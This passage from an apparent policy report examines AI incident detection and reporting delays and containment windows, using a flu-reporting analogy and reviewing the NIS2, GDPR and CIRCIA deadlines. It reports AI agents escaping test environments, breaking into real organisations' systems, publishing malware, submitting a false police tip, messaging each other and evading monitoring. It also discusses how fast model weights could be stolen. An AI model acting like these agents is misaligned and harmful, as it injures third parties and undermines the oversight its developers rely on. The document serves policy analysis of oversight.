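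The authorities waited at most ten days to be notified, and perhaps much less. Mistaking the publication date for the notification date would make the wait look like two months. WHO's announcements of H5N1 cases can mislead in the same way.

Anthropic closed accounts and contacted victims while it was still working out how large the campaign was. This saves time in the same way as notifying WHO while a laboratory is still testing a sample. But without more exact dates, outsiders cannot tell whether the authorities heard on the first day or the tenth.

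Sometimes a company has good reason to tell officials before the public. Late in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects online payments and private messages. In a joint statement on 5 December they said that they had restricted access to the findings. Publishing the details at once could have let criminals use them before anyone had replaced the weak systems. Readers therefore cannot tell from the public delay how quickly the companies told officials.

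A late or reluctant public statement also doesn't prove that a company told nobody. In May 2026, Google's Gemini model guessed passwords to get into the websites of three real companies during a security test. Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which cites a September report in The Verge. Google might have told the three companies, or a government, months earlier.

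### Noticing what a model has done

In the 2026 test failures, the delay came at an earlier stage. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In response, Anthropic checked its own tests two days later and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

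In the tests, Claude had to break into a made-up company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests. In three incidents, Claude got into the computers of real organisations. In the most serious, it reached a database and extracted passwords and other credentials. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour, before the public software registry automatically removed it.

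The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July, saw the first signs of trouble that day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By Friday it had identified all three incidents in records of 141,006 test runs. On Monday it told Irregular and tried to tell the three victims, but it had reached only two of them when it published on 30 July. Neither had noticed the break-in.

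So the oldest incident had gone unnoticed for about three to four months, although the evidence was in the company's records the whole time and the company took two days to find it once it looked. As with the Sylhet child's sample, most of the delay came before the investigation began.

However, the quick method Anthropic used for its July search missed a group of test runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company chose this method partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents fast. It found the missed runs in August only because it was gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that was to review the incidents. The runs contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan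 picked out 9.2 million for Claude to examine, and Claude found no further cases as serious as the four already known.

Even that search missed an incident on 18 July, five days before the first review began, in which another Claude model sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The model's task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips. It wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but not to submit forms.

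Anthropic discovered the false homicide tip on 28 September, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The police said the company told them on 7 October, CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. A note in Anthropic's own account gives the date as 8 October, perhaps because the company met the police that day.

Claude had also sent visa applications to the US State Department. A department official told Axios that a model in testing had submitted one in May and 19 in August through a public form (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the department on 8 October.

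The table compares the number of days before and after detection. Some figures are ranges because the sources give only a month, and "late September" is taken as 21 to 30 September.

| Incident | Onset to detection | Detection to first outside notice |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins, earliest case | 84 to 113 | 4 (victims) |
| False murder tip | 72 | 9 or 10 (police) |
| Visa application in May | 113 to 152 | 8 to 17 (State Department) |
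| Visa applications in August | 21 to 60 | 8 to 17 (State Department) |

For the murder tip, the police were first told after 81 days, and 72 of those days passed before detection. A law requiring a report within an hour of discovery would have cut the total by only about nine days.

None of these incidents is known to have caused lasting harm. The police form's spam filter caught the false tip, and nobody passed it on to detectives. The State Department processed none of the applications. This may partly explain the long delays. If a detective had received the false tip, they might have called Anthropic within days, but the failed tip left nothing for outsiders to notice.

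### From discovery to notification

Anthropic says it informed the police "as soon as our technical review was complete", which took nine or ten days. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", a complaint that covers both the company's failure to notice the tip and its decision to investigate before reporting it.

The criticism of the second part seems fair. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026), the police found the tip in the website's records after Anthropic notified them. A short message on 28 September giving the site's name and the time of the tip would probably have let them find it then. Anthropic could have worked out afterwards why the model had sent the tip.

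A company has some reason to wait when it is unsure what its model did. Anthropic was dealing with several kinds of misbehaviour at once, and some of the evidence may have been hard to interpret. For example, Claude had run commands on a university's server, and had used an access token it found on a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the fee. A company that reported every oddity in its records would waste many agencies' time. But when the incident involves a web form addressed to the police, there is little doubt that the police are the authority to tell.

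Finding the right recipient does not seem to have taken long in these cases, except for the one victim Anthropic could not reach in July. The number of recipients may become a problem as incidents multiply. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic says it briefed the White House and notified each US agency involved, at federal, state and local level. It does not name them, partly at the organisations' request, so outsiders cannot check when each one was told.

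Anthropic's July post doesn't mention a report to any government. If the break-ins were a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed, a report to the AI Office would have been due on 28 July. The company could have sent one without mentioning it in the post.

A government can also be the first to learn of an incident. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's security tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

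Both companies have changed their practices, mostly in ways that should prevent incidents or reveal them sooner. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It says that, in trials, new software tools blocked every case in its October report. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September until it had better safeguards, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. By then it had disclosed that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

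Conrad Stosz, who used to run the US government's centre for AI standards and now works at the AI oversight organisation Transluce, welcomed Anthropic's October disclosure but said it showed the need for independent checks. Dates need such checks as well as behaviour, because almost every date of detection or notification in these timelines, apart from those given by the police and the State Department, comes from the company whose speed is in question.

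### "Immediately", says the White House

The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, responded to the visa applications and the murder tip on 9 October. It said AI companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It added that this was "not optional" and that it would not tolerate delayed notification. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the instruction a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI companies.

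The statement refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers but, as Curi and colleagues noted, does not explain how the government would enforce the demand or punish a company that ignored it. It also does not set a deadline in hours or define which incidents count. Reporting incidents "immediately" would not shorten the months before discovery, which made up most of the delay in the cases that had angered the task force.

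The officials' response may discourage future reports. Anthropic reported incidents that the agencies had not noticed, and officials publicly condemned the "fraudulent use" of their systems. A rival that finds something similar might conclude that it is safer to search less thoroughly. But the victims were the police and a government department, and neither had agreed to take part in a test, so officials could not reasonably have been expected just to thank the company.

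Five days later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent legal demands for documents to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The demands followed several incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites, or had acted deceptively or aggressively in tests. The inquiry concerns possible harm to consumers, so late notification may not be its main subject. But internal documents could supply details missing from the public record, such as when staff first raised a concern and who decided to wait.

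### What has California received?

There is no public count of the critical safety incidents companies have reported to California since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Individual reports are confidential, and the first yearly summary is not due until January 2027.

SB 53 probably did not require companies to report most of the incidents described here. The break-ins, the false tip and the visa applications are not known to have injured anyone. People died in Tumbler Ridge, but a person carried out the attack, and the law's definition of a catastrophic risk requires far more deaths or damage and a much larger role for the model. California might therefore have received no reports of these incidents even if every company had obeyed the law.

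The most likely exceptions involve deception. Mills reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of troubling behaviour, including attempts by models to evade monitoring. Some of the behaviour occurred in tests meant to provoke it, which the law exempts. If a model behaved this way during ordinary work, its developer would have to decide whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. An empty summary in January could mean that no episode met that standard, or that companies had set a high threshold for reporting, much as OpenAI did for calling the police.

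*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how California should implement SB 53, says the state still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report treats the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for future policy. On that view, a law that misses most of the incidents that alarmed Washington in 2026 is not yet serving its purpose, whatever deadline it sets.

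### Why there is no typical delay

The average delay across these six cases would mean very little. They are a tiny and unusual sample of the episodes that companies are investigating, and all six come from two companies. They became public because a journalist uncovered them, a victim complained or the company chose to publish. Journalists are more likely to pursue a scandalous delay, which would raise the average, while a company may be more willing to publish an incident that it handled quickly, which would lower it. Nobody knows which bias is stronger.

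The average delay for recent incidents also looks shorter than it is, because incidents with long delays have not come to light yet. Suppose two incidents begin on 1 November 2026, and the developer notices one after ten days and the other after 240. In early December only the first is known, so the average delay appears to be ten days. The true average is 125 days, but nobody can calculate it until the following summer.

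Finally, a company that searches hard for incidents can look worse than one that doesn't, as Bangladesh did because of its hospital sampling. The delay of at least six months for Anthropic's January break-in is known only because the company went back through its records and published what it found.

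## How long does an AI incident stay containable?

How long an AI incident stays containable depends on the kind of incident. A hacker can move from one computer to the next in under half an hour, while a fault that a company finds before releasing a model can stay harmless for as long as the model stays isolated. The table gives rough containment windows for five kinds of incident, which are judgements based on the evidence below, not measurements.

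| Incident | Window opens when | Window closes when | Rough length | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen model weights | The transfer begins | The thief has a complete copy out of reach | Under a day to several months | The developer |
| Continuing misuse campaign | Someone detects it | The attackers have what they wanted | Minutes to hours for each victim, days to months for the campaign | Developers and victims |
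| Weakness shared by several developers' models | A developer or researcher finds it | Attackers use it widely | None to a few weeks | Each affected developer |
| User who appears to plan violence | Staff notice warning signs | The person attacks | Hours to many months | The police |
| Failure found before release | Staff notice it | The model is released or escapes | Days, or indefinitely if the model stays contained | The developer |

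### Stolen model weights

A model's weights are a very large file, so stealing them over a network takes time, and the developer can stop the theft by cutting the connection. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) distinguish three speeds of theft in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A thief who controls thousands of servers could finish before any person had time to intervene. A theft lasting days or weeks gives security staff a chance to notice. By the end of a theft that takes months or years, the model may no longer be worth having.

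Precautions can greatly slow the theft of a model's weights. Rinberg and colleagues studied thieves who hide pieces of the weights in a model's ordinary answers. Their defence checks the answers against what the model should have produced. In one test, this left less than 0.5% of the information in the answers available for hiding anything, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. They estimated that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. But Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, calculated that thieves who compress the weights first could finish in days instead of months. Both results come from modelled thefts, not real ones.

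The extra time helps only if someone is monitoring for theft. If staff have a 1% chance each day of noticing a theft in progress, they will catch a one-day theft 1% of the time and a 200-day theft about 87% of the time. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in May 2025 for this reason. With these limits, a thief has to move the weights slowly or cause a surge in traffic that security systems can block.

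Once a complete copy of a model's weights is outside the developer's systems, the developer can't switch it off. If the copy sits on one known server, the police or the hosting company might still seize it. If the thief publishes it, the chance to contain it is gone within hours. In 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Trend Micro reported that copies appeared in thousands of online code repositories within hours, despite Anthropic's takedown notices. Weights are bulkier than source code and would spread more slowly, but takedown notices would work no better. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* says that nobody can contain weights after a company releases them on purpose, and that anyone can alter them to get round the safeguards.

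After someone steals an AI model, people can still limit what the thief does with the copy. Models that anyone can download lag less than a year behind the leading closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A stolen frontier model therefore gives the thief an advantage over freely available models for some months. If software makers, banks and hospitals knew about the theft, they could spend those months fixing the weaknesses the stolen model is best at finding. The developer has commercial reasons to keep quiet, so these organizations may well need a regulator to tell them.

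### A continuing misuse campaign

In a hacking campaign, the harm grows with each new victim. In 2025, criminals who broke into one system took 29 minutes on average to move to another, and the fastest took 27 seconds, according to the security company CrowdStrike (2026). Often one group breaks in and passes access to a second group, which does the damage. *M-Trends 2026*, a report from Google's security firm Mandiant, put the median time for that hand-off at more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). No report to a government could arrive in time to help the first victim.

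These figures cover computer break-ins in general, and there is no equivalent average for attacks that rely on AI models. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not see 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and that most successful breaches still resulted from ordinary human and organisational failures.

A campaign lasts much longer than a single break-in. In 2025, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, or 122 days in espionage cases. Developers therefore often have days or weeks to protect later victims by closing the attackers' accounts. But closing an account doesn't remove an intruder already inside a victim's network, which only the victim can do, usually with help.

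The developer also has to find the accounts. In April 2026 a handful of people got into Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking abilities, on the day the company announced it (Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026)). They had not used it for cyberattacks. But they still had access about two weeks later, according to Fortune (2026), even though the model ran on servers where Anthropic could withdraw access, which a developer can't do with stolen weights.

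Some campaigns target several companies' models at once. In September 2026, three US security agencies warned that six AI firms based in China had been copying the capabilities of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The firms used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Each developer sees only the suspicious traffic to its own models. An authority that receives reports from all four developers can recognise the pattern sooner, just as health officials recognise a cluster by comparing individual cases.

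The evidence can also disappear. Kutscher describes intruders who stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while companies commonly keep their records for 90 days. By the time anyone notices such an intruder, it may be impossible to tell how the break-in happened or how far it went.

### A weakness in several developers' models

A trick that gets past one model's safeguards may work on other companies' models too. The number of people who know it grows as they share it, which they can do as fast as they can send a message. The *International AI Safety Report* found that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If every attempt has the same chance and none affects the next, that is about 7% per attempt, and the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 97%. Persistent attackers will therefore find many weaknesses even if nobody publishes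 them.

That figure measures how often attacks succeed, not how quickly a trick spreads between companies. The closest measure of speed comes from ordinary software, where Mandiant estimated that attackers in 2025 began exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before its maker released a fix. If AI weaknesses are similar, the containment window will often have closed before the developer knows about the weakness.

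Each developer can repair its own model. Anthropic said in 2025 that it believed it could do this rapidly by generating many variants of a newly discovered trick and training a filter to recognise them. It gave no number of days, so "a few weeks" in the table is a guess at the upper end. A developer can't start until it knows about the weakness, and if it has released the model's weights, it can't repair the copies people already have.

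One company's disclosure can help another find its own incidents. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that models at both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other companies during internal tests. Anthropic found its cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check.

The makers of ordinary software need these warnings too. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI's models exploited a flaw in Artifactory, a program that OpenAI used to manage software packages. By 8 July OpenAI had reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). For up to 12 days, anyone else running a version with that flaw was exposed without a warning from OpenAI.

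### A user who appears to plan violence

Here the harm happens all at once, in the attack, and nobody can undo it. The window lasts until the person acts, and the company's staff can't know when that will be. About eight months passed between OpenAI's ban of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account and the shooting, but another user might act the same evening. One case can't establish a typical length, and this one became public only because the attack took place. Threats that came to nothing, or that police stopped, are much less likely to be known.

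Of the five kinds of incident, this one is the least like a flu outbreak. Closing the account takes away a tool but leaves the person free to carry out the plan. The police can visit and look for weapons. An AI regulator can't, so sending the warning through one would only delay it. A 72-hour or 15-day deadline for reports to a regulator does little to speed up the decision that matters most here, whether staff call the police.

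### A failure found before release

A company's control over whether and when to release a model doesn't give it unlimited time to deal with a dangerous fault, because a model can cause harm without being released. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May an internal team saw AI agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool flagged further activity on 27 June, but the run continued until the affected service failed on 4 July, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI then withdrew exposed credentials, started rebuilding the service and resumed its tests on 7 July. The attack began on 9 July. The containment window was therefore about six weeks counting from the first observation, 12 days from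 the monitoring alert, or five days from the service failure.

The other team had detected the incident in May, but the people who handled the July failure didn't know what that team had seen or how much it mattered. They repaired the service without realising what the agents had been using it for.

The attack moved quickly once it began. The agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server on 11 July and had administrator-level access to several groups of servers by the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that they took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or two to three a minute, and that most failed. Hugging Face's explanation was that AI agents can test many more routes than earlier attackers could and replace failed ones faster.

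Hugging Face, the victim, ended the attack two days after detecting it, without knowing who was behind it, according to Tom's Hardware. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch to ask whether OpenAI itself was affected. On 20 July OpenAI asked for help cancelling stolen credentials it had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

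An earlier report to a regulator could not have led to a warning for Hugging Face, because nobody knew in June that it would be attacked. The regulator could have urged OpenAI to stop the tests, but OpenAI was already free to do that. The main benefit might have come from preparing the report, because someone senior would have had to ask what staff had seen and might have heard about the messages from May.

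### What twelve extra days could cost

Nobody has measured a growth rate for any of these incidents. The effect of different rates is easy to calculate, though, by assuming that some harm doubles at a steady pace:

harm after t days = harm at the start × 2^(t ÷ doubling time in days)

| Assumed doubling time | After 24 hours | After 72 hours | After 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold | 4.4-fold |
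| 3 days | 1.3-fold | 2-fold | 32-fold |
| 1 day | 2-fold | 8-fold | about 33,000-fold |

The last two columns match New York's and California's reporting limits. Harm that doubles every three days is 16 times as great on day 15 as on day 3, and harm that doubles daily is 4,096 times as great.

All these doubling times are assumptions. The comparison also assumes that nobody acts before the report arrives and that somebody stops the harm immediately afterward. If a developer closes the criminal's account on the first day, waiting until the fifteenth to report may make little difference. Daily doubling also can't continue indefinitely, because a program spreading from one hospital would run out of hospitals well before it reached 33,000.

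Harm doubles only when it leads to more harm. A program that copies itself can do this, because each infected computer infects others. So can a trick for getting past safeguards, if each person who learns it tells several more. Many AI incidents develop differently:

- When an agent deletes a company's records, all the damage is done within minutes. Backups matter, and the date of the report hardly does.
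- When a user plans an attack, the harm stays at zero and then happens all at once.
- When a fixed group of hackers breaks into two organisations a day, there are six victims after 72 hours and 30 after 15 days. That is five times as many, a long way from 4,096.
- When a file leaks, copies may spread for a few hours and then level off. A report on day 3 and one on day 15 are then both too late to stop the spread.

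A fixed group of hackers that uses AI agents can add more agents without recruiting anyone, so its campaign could speed up for as long as the group can pay for the computing power or steal it.

### Where the comparison with flu breaks down

WHO's two-to-three-week window was a rough estimate, but it was based on biological quantities, such as the generation time of flu, that were unlikely to change much while officials wrote their plans. Computer crime changes far faster, and between 2022 and 2025 the hand-off between criminal groups became more than 1,300 times quicker. A window calculated from the 2022 figure would have been far too long by 2025, and any window proposed for AI now could become outdated in the same way.

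Attackers also respond to what defenders do. A criminal whose account has been closed can open another or switch to a different company's model. A virus can evolve resistance to a drug, but it can't deliberately change how it spreads to avoid containment measures.

The strongest objection is that an AI developer, unlike the district doctor, can often end the danger without outside help. In those cases, the report to the regulator is useful for learning from the incident but not for containing it.

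Even when a developer can't contain an incident alone, the regulator may have no equivalent of WHO's stockpile of antiviral drugs. The Future Society, a think tank, says that "reporting is not response" and points out that no US federal plan covers what happens once an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold.

### Is there an antiviral stockpile for AI?

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how well the US government could detect and prepare for urgent AI threats to national security. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites work by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggesting that governments were underprepared for a major AI incident in the next one to three years.

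Much of this research concerns loss of control, in which people can no longer adequately restrain an AI system that acts on its own. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when such an event should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. If they are right, loss of control has a containment window, but nobody can yet say how long it lasts or agree on the signs that it has opened. They recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting.

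Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, tried to work out what a stockpile would contain. They listed things a government might have to do in a crisis, such as mobilising its institutions or restricting a model's use, rather than trying to predict the most likely crisis. They then judged whether a government could do each in time across a range of scenarios. In the vast majority of cases, it could not without specific preparation. Existing institutions could improvise some of the response to biological and cyber attacks, but less of the response to a loss of control.

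Some of their loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated, with no substitute for any of them. This makes a response fragile, because if each of 12 capabilities has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 work is only 28%. However, the pilot is small, covering 13 of 65 capabilities, and the team rated each at most twice, using its own judgement instead of a panel of experts. The results can suggest where governments might look for gaps, but they don't measure how large those gaps are.

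For the fastest events, the stockpile would have to work without waiting for a report. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) writes that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. For accidental ones, such as many AI systems interacting too quickly for anyone to oversee, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit-breakers, which are automatic interventions set up in advance, like the rules that halt trading when share prices collapse. If a system actively works against its controllers, officials would have to authorise a planned series of increasingly drastic measures, up to shutting down networks or power. This response takes time, and officials can't begin it until someone tells them what is happening.

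Other proposals would save time by settling procedures beforehand. Chatham House suggests ready-made arrangements that international bodies could activate without waiting for states to agree. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), China has a general emergency law with separate phases for preparation, early warning, response and recovery, and its cybersecurity standards committee has adopted a similar framework for AI. But gaps remain in putting incident response into practice, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which predicts that frontier AI will cause some incidents even with safeguards.

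### What other people could do with a report

A regulator without a stockpile can still pass on a warning, and for some incidents that may be enough. Organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in only 52% of the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025. In the rest, they presumably heard from someone else, perhaps sometimes the attacker demanding money. Many victims of an AI-assisted attack will depend on outsiders to alert them, and the developer whose model the attackers used may be the first outsider to know.

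Between 16 and 20 July, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it and OpenAI knew that its own agents had been misbehaving, but neither company knew both facts. An authority that had received OpenAI's account of the 4 July failure could have compared it with Hugging Face's disclosure and perhaps connected the two on 16 July. The attack was already over, so the four-day delay probably did little harm, but it could have done a great deal if the attack had still been spreading.

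The flu comparison is most useful for incidents that cross from one organisation to another, such as a campaign that uses four companies' models, a weakness that several developers share, or a stolen model held by someone who intends to use it. In these cases the developer can contain only part of the incident, and a delay in its report leaves everyone else less time to respond.

Competing companies can share this sort of information under the right arrangements. The Singapore Consensus gives the example of rival aircraft manufacturers pooling accident data. But a warning about an AI weakness can also help attackers, which is rarely a concern with a flu report. If a regulator tells 50 companies about a trick that defeats their safeguards, and one of them leaks it before the others have a fix, the warning will have shortened the containment window. The regulator could tell the affected developers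 first and the public later, but it may not know which developers are affected until they have tested their own models.

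## How should a reporting deadline be designed?

A reporting rule can require a short warning first and an explanation later, so lawmakers don't have to choose between speed and accuracy. The EU's main cybersecurity law gives companies 24 hours for the warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice and about another month for the final report. But a short deadline achieves little if the company can choose when it starts, if nobody reads the warning, or if the company is worse off reporting than staying silent.

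### One hour or sixty days

A short deadline lets other people protect themselves or help while there is still time. A longer one gives investigators time to find out what happened, so the recipient gets fewer incomplete, mistaken or unnecessary reports. American regulators use both. Nuclear power plants must call the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of many lesser events. For many of these events, they then have 60 days to send a written report. A hospital that loses the medical records of 500 or more people has up to 60 days to make its first report to the federal health department.

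The difference makes some sense because the nuclear regulator may have to advise during an emergency, whereas the health department mostly checks afterwards how the hospital handled the records. But the hospital also has up to 60 days to tell the patients, and a thief can use their details in the meantime.

Short deadlines do produce mistaken reports. Nuclear operators sometimes call about an event and later find that it didn't qualify. The commission lets them withdraw the report, so a mistake means only a phone call and some paperwork.

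The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. In September 2018, four months after the law took effect, Britain's deputy information commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, said the regulator was getting about 500 calls a week. Roughly a third of the callers decided, after talking to staff, that they had nothing to report. Some reports lacked detail, and not only because companies were short of time. Dipple-Johnstone complained of callers whose lawyers hadn't authorised them to give any details.

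EU governments now want fewer and later reports under the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026. The position would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require a report only when a breach probably puts people at high risk. Today companies must report every breach unless it is unlikely to cause any risk, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The change isn't law yet, and Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

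The EU's data protection authorities support both changes and don't expect them to reduce protection for individuals, according to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*. Their view carries weight because they read the reports. But most of those reports concern data that has already leaked, where an extra day matters less than in an attack that is still spreading. This experience also mostly concerns how many reports arrive and how good they are, and none of it shows how much harm an earlier report prevents.

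### How NIS2 splits the report

NIS2 is an EU directive on cybersecurity for important services, from power grids to cloud computing. Its drafters wanted quick reports, which can limit an incident's spread and let a company ask for help, and also thorough ones, from which others can learn. They divided the work into stages, set out in the directive's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database:

1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, the company sends an early warning. It includes only what the authority needs to know that something is happening, plus any suspicion of a crime or of effects in other countries.
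2. The authority replies, within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, if the company asks, advice on limiting the damage.
3. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, the company sends a fuller notification. This gives a first assessment of how severe the incident is, and any technical traces that could help others recognise the same attack.
4. The authority may ask for updates at any point after that.
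5. Within a month of the notification, the company sends a final report with the likely cause, the countermeasures and any effects abroad. If the incident is still going on, a progress report is due instead, and the final report follows within a month of the company's dealing with it.

Companies do not have to explain the cause of an incident in the first three days. Luxembourg's regulator, ILR, tells companies they can send an early warning before they can determine the incident's impact, even if it may turn out not to be significant.

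One objection to a short deadline is that the people writing the report are the same people who should be stopping the attack. NIS2 tells governments to make sure that reporting doesn't take staff away from more urgent work. A warning of a few lines probably won't do that, but an assessment due within 72 hours could at a small company.

There is little evidence yet on whether the stages reduce harm. Governments had to write NIS2 into national law by October 2024, and most missed that deadline. The EU has nevertheless extended the approach to makers of digital products. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report severe security incidents on the same 24-hour, 72-hour and one-month schedule, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

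### The American rule that hasn't started

The United States has been trying to introduce a similar duty since 2022, when Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). The government previously relied on companies to volunteer information, but the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks raised doubts about that approach, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

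| | NIS2 | GDPR | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Becoming aware of a breach of personal data | Reasonable belief that a qualifying incident occurred |
| First report | 24 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom |
| Later reports | 72 hours, then a month | Details in phases, no fixed date | Updates when important new facts emerge |
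| Status in December 2026 | In force, through national laws | In force, changes under negotiation | Final rule not yet in effect |

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing the detailed rule. It sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November, as Mascellino reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Many commenters had asked for a narrower scope and a better fit with other federal rules. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

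More than four years after Congress chose a 72-hour reporting limit, no power company has to meet it. Lawmakers who write an AI deadline and leave an agency to define the incidents could wait as long for it to take effect. They could avoid some of this delay by making a simple reporting duty effective at once and letting the agency refine it later.

### A first report when the cause is unknown

OpenAI's test failure of July 2026, which led to the attack on Hugging Face, shows what an early warning about AI might look like. Suppose a rule like NIS2 had applied, and OpenAI had become aware of a significant incident on 4 July, when the service its agents were using failed. The company might have sent these reports:

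| Question | Early warning, by 5 July | Notification, by 7 July | Final report, by 7 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | A service used in internal AI tests failed after unusual activity by the agents | Which systems the agents used and which credentials they could reach | A full timeline, including what another team saw in May |
| Is it over? | Tests stopped, credentials being withdrawn | What has to be true before tests resume | What the company changed |
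| Who else may be affected? | Not known | The maker of the software the agents exploited | Every outside organisation the agents reached |
| Why did it happen? | Not known | Possible explanations | The likely cause |

The authority's reply would have been due by 6 July, a day before the tests resumed. An official might have asked whether anyone else at the company had seen the agents do something similar, and the people rebuilding the service might then have learned about the May observations. But the official could just as easily have sent only an acknowledgement.

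A first AI report also needs to give the model and version, the time of the event, and a person the authority can reach at night. The company should mark which parts the authority may pass on, and to whom. Cybersecurity teams already do this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that range from "for the named recipients only" to "public". The company can leave out users' conversations and the exact wording of a trick that defeats its safeguards until the authority has a reason to ask for them. If the company doesn't know something, writing "not known" helps the authority see which questions to ask next.

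### When the clock should start

Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it has caused, or is *capable* of causing, serious disruption, loss or damage. The US state laws on AI mostly require a report only after an injury or a death. In the earlier example of the water-treatment plant, the reporting period would begin under NIS2 by day 10, when investigators confirm the model's escape, even if the cause was only a permissions error. Under the state laws, it would begin with the injury on day 20. That ten-day difference is almost as large as the 12 days that California would save by cutting its reporting limit from 15 days to three.

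Starting the clock at suspicion instead of confirmation saves more time still, but somebody has to read the false alarms. The cost is easy to estimate:

staff hours per real incident = hours to check one warning ÷ share of warnings that prove real

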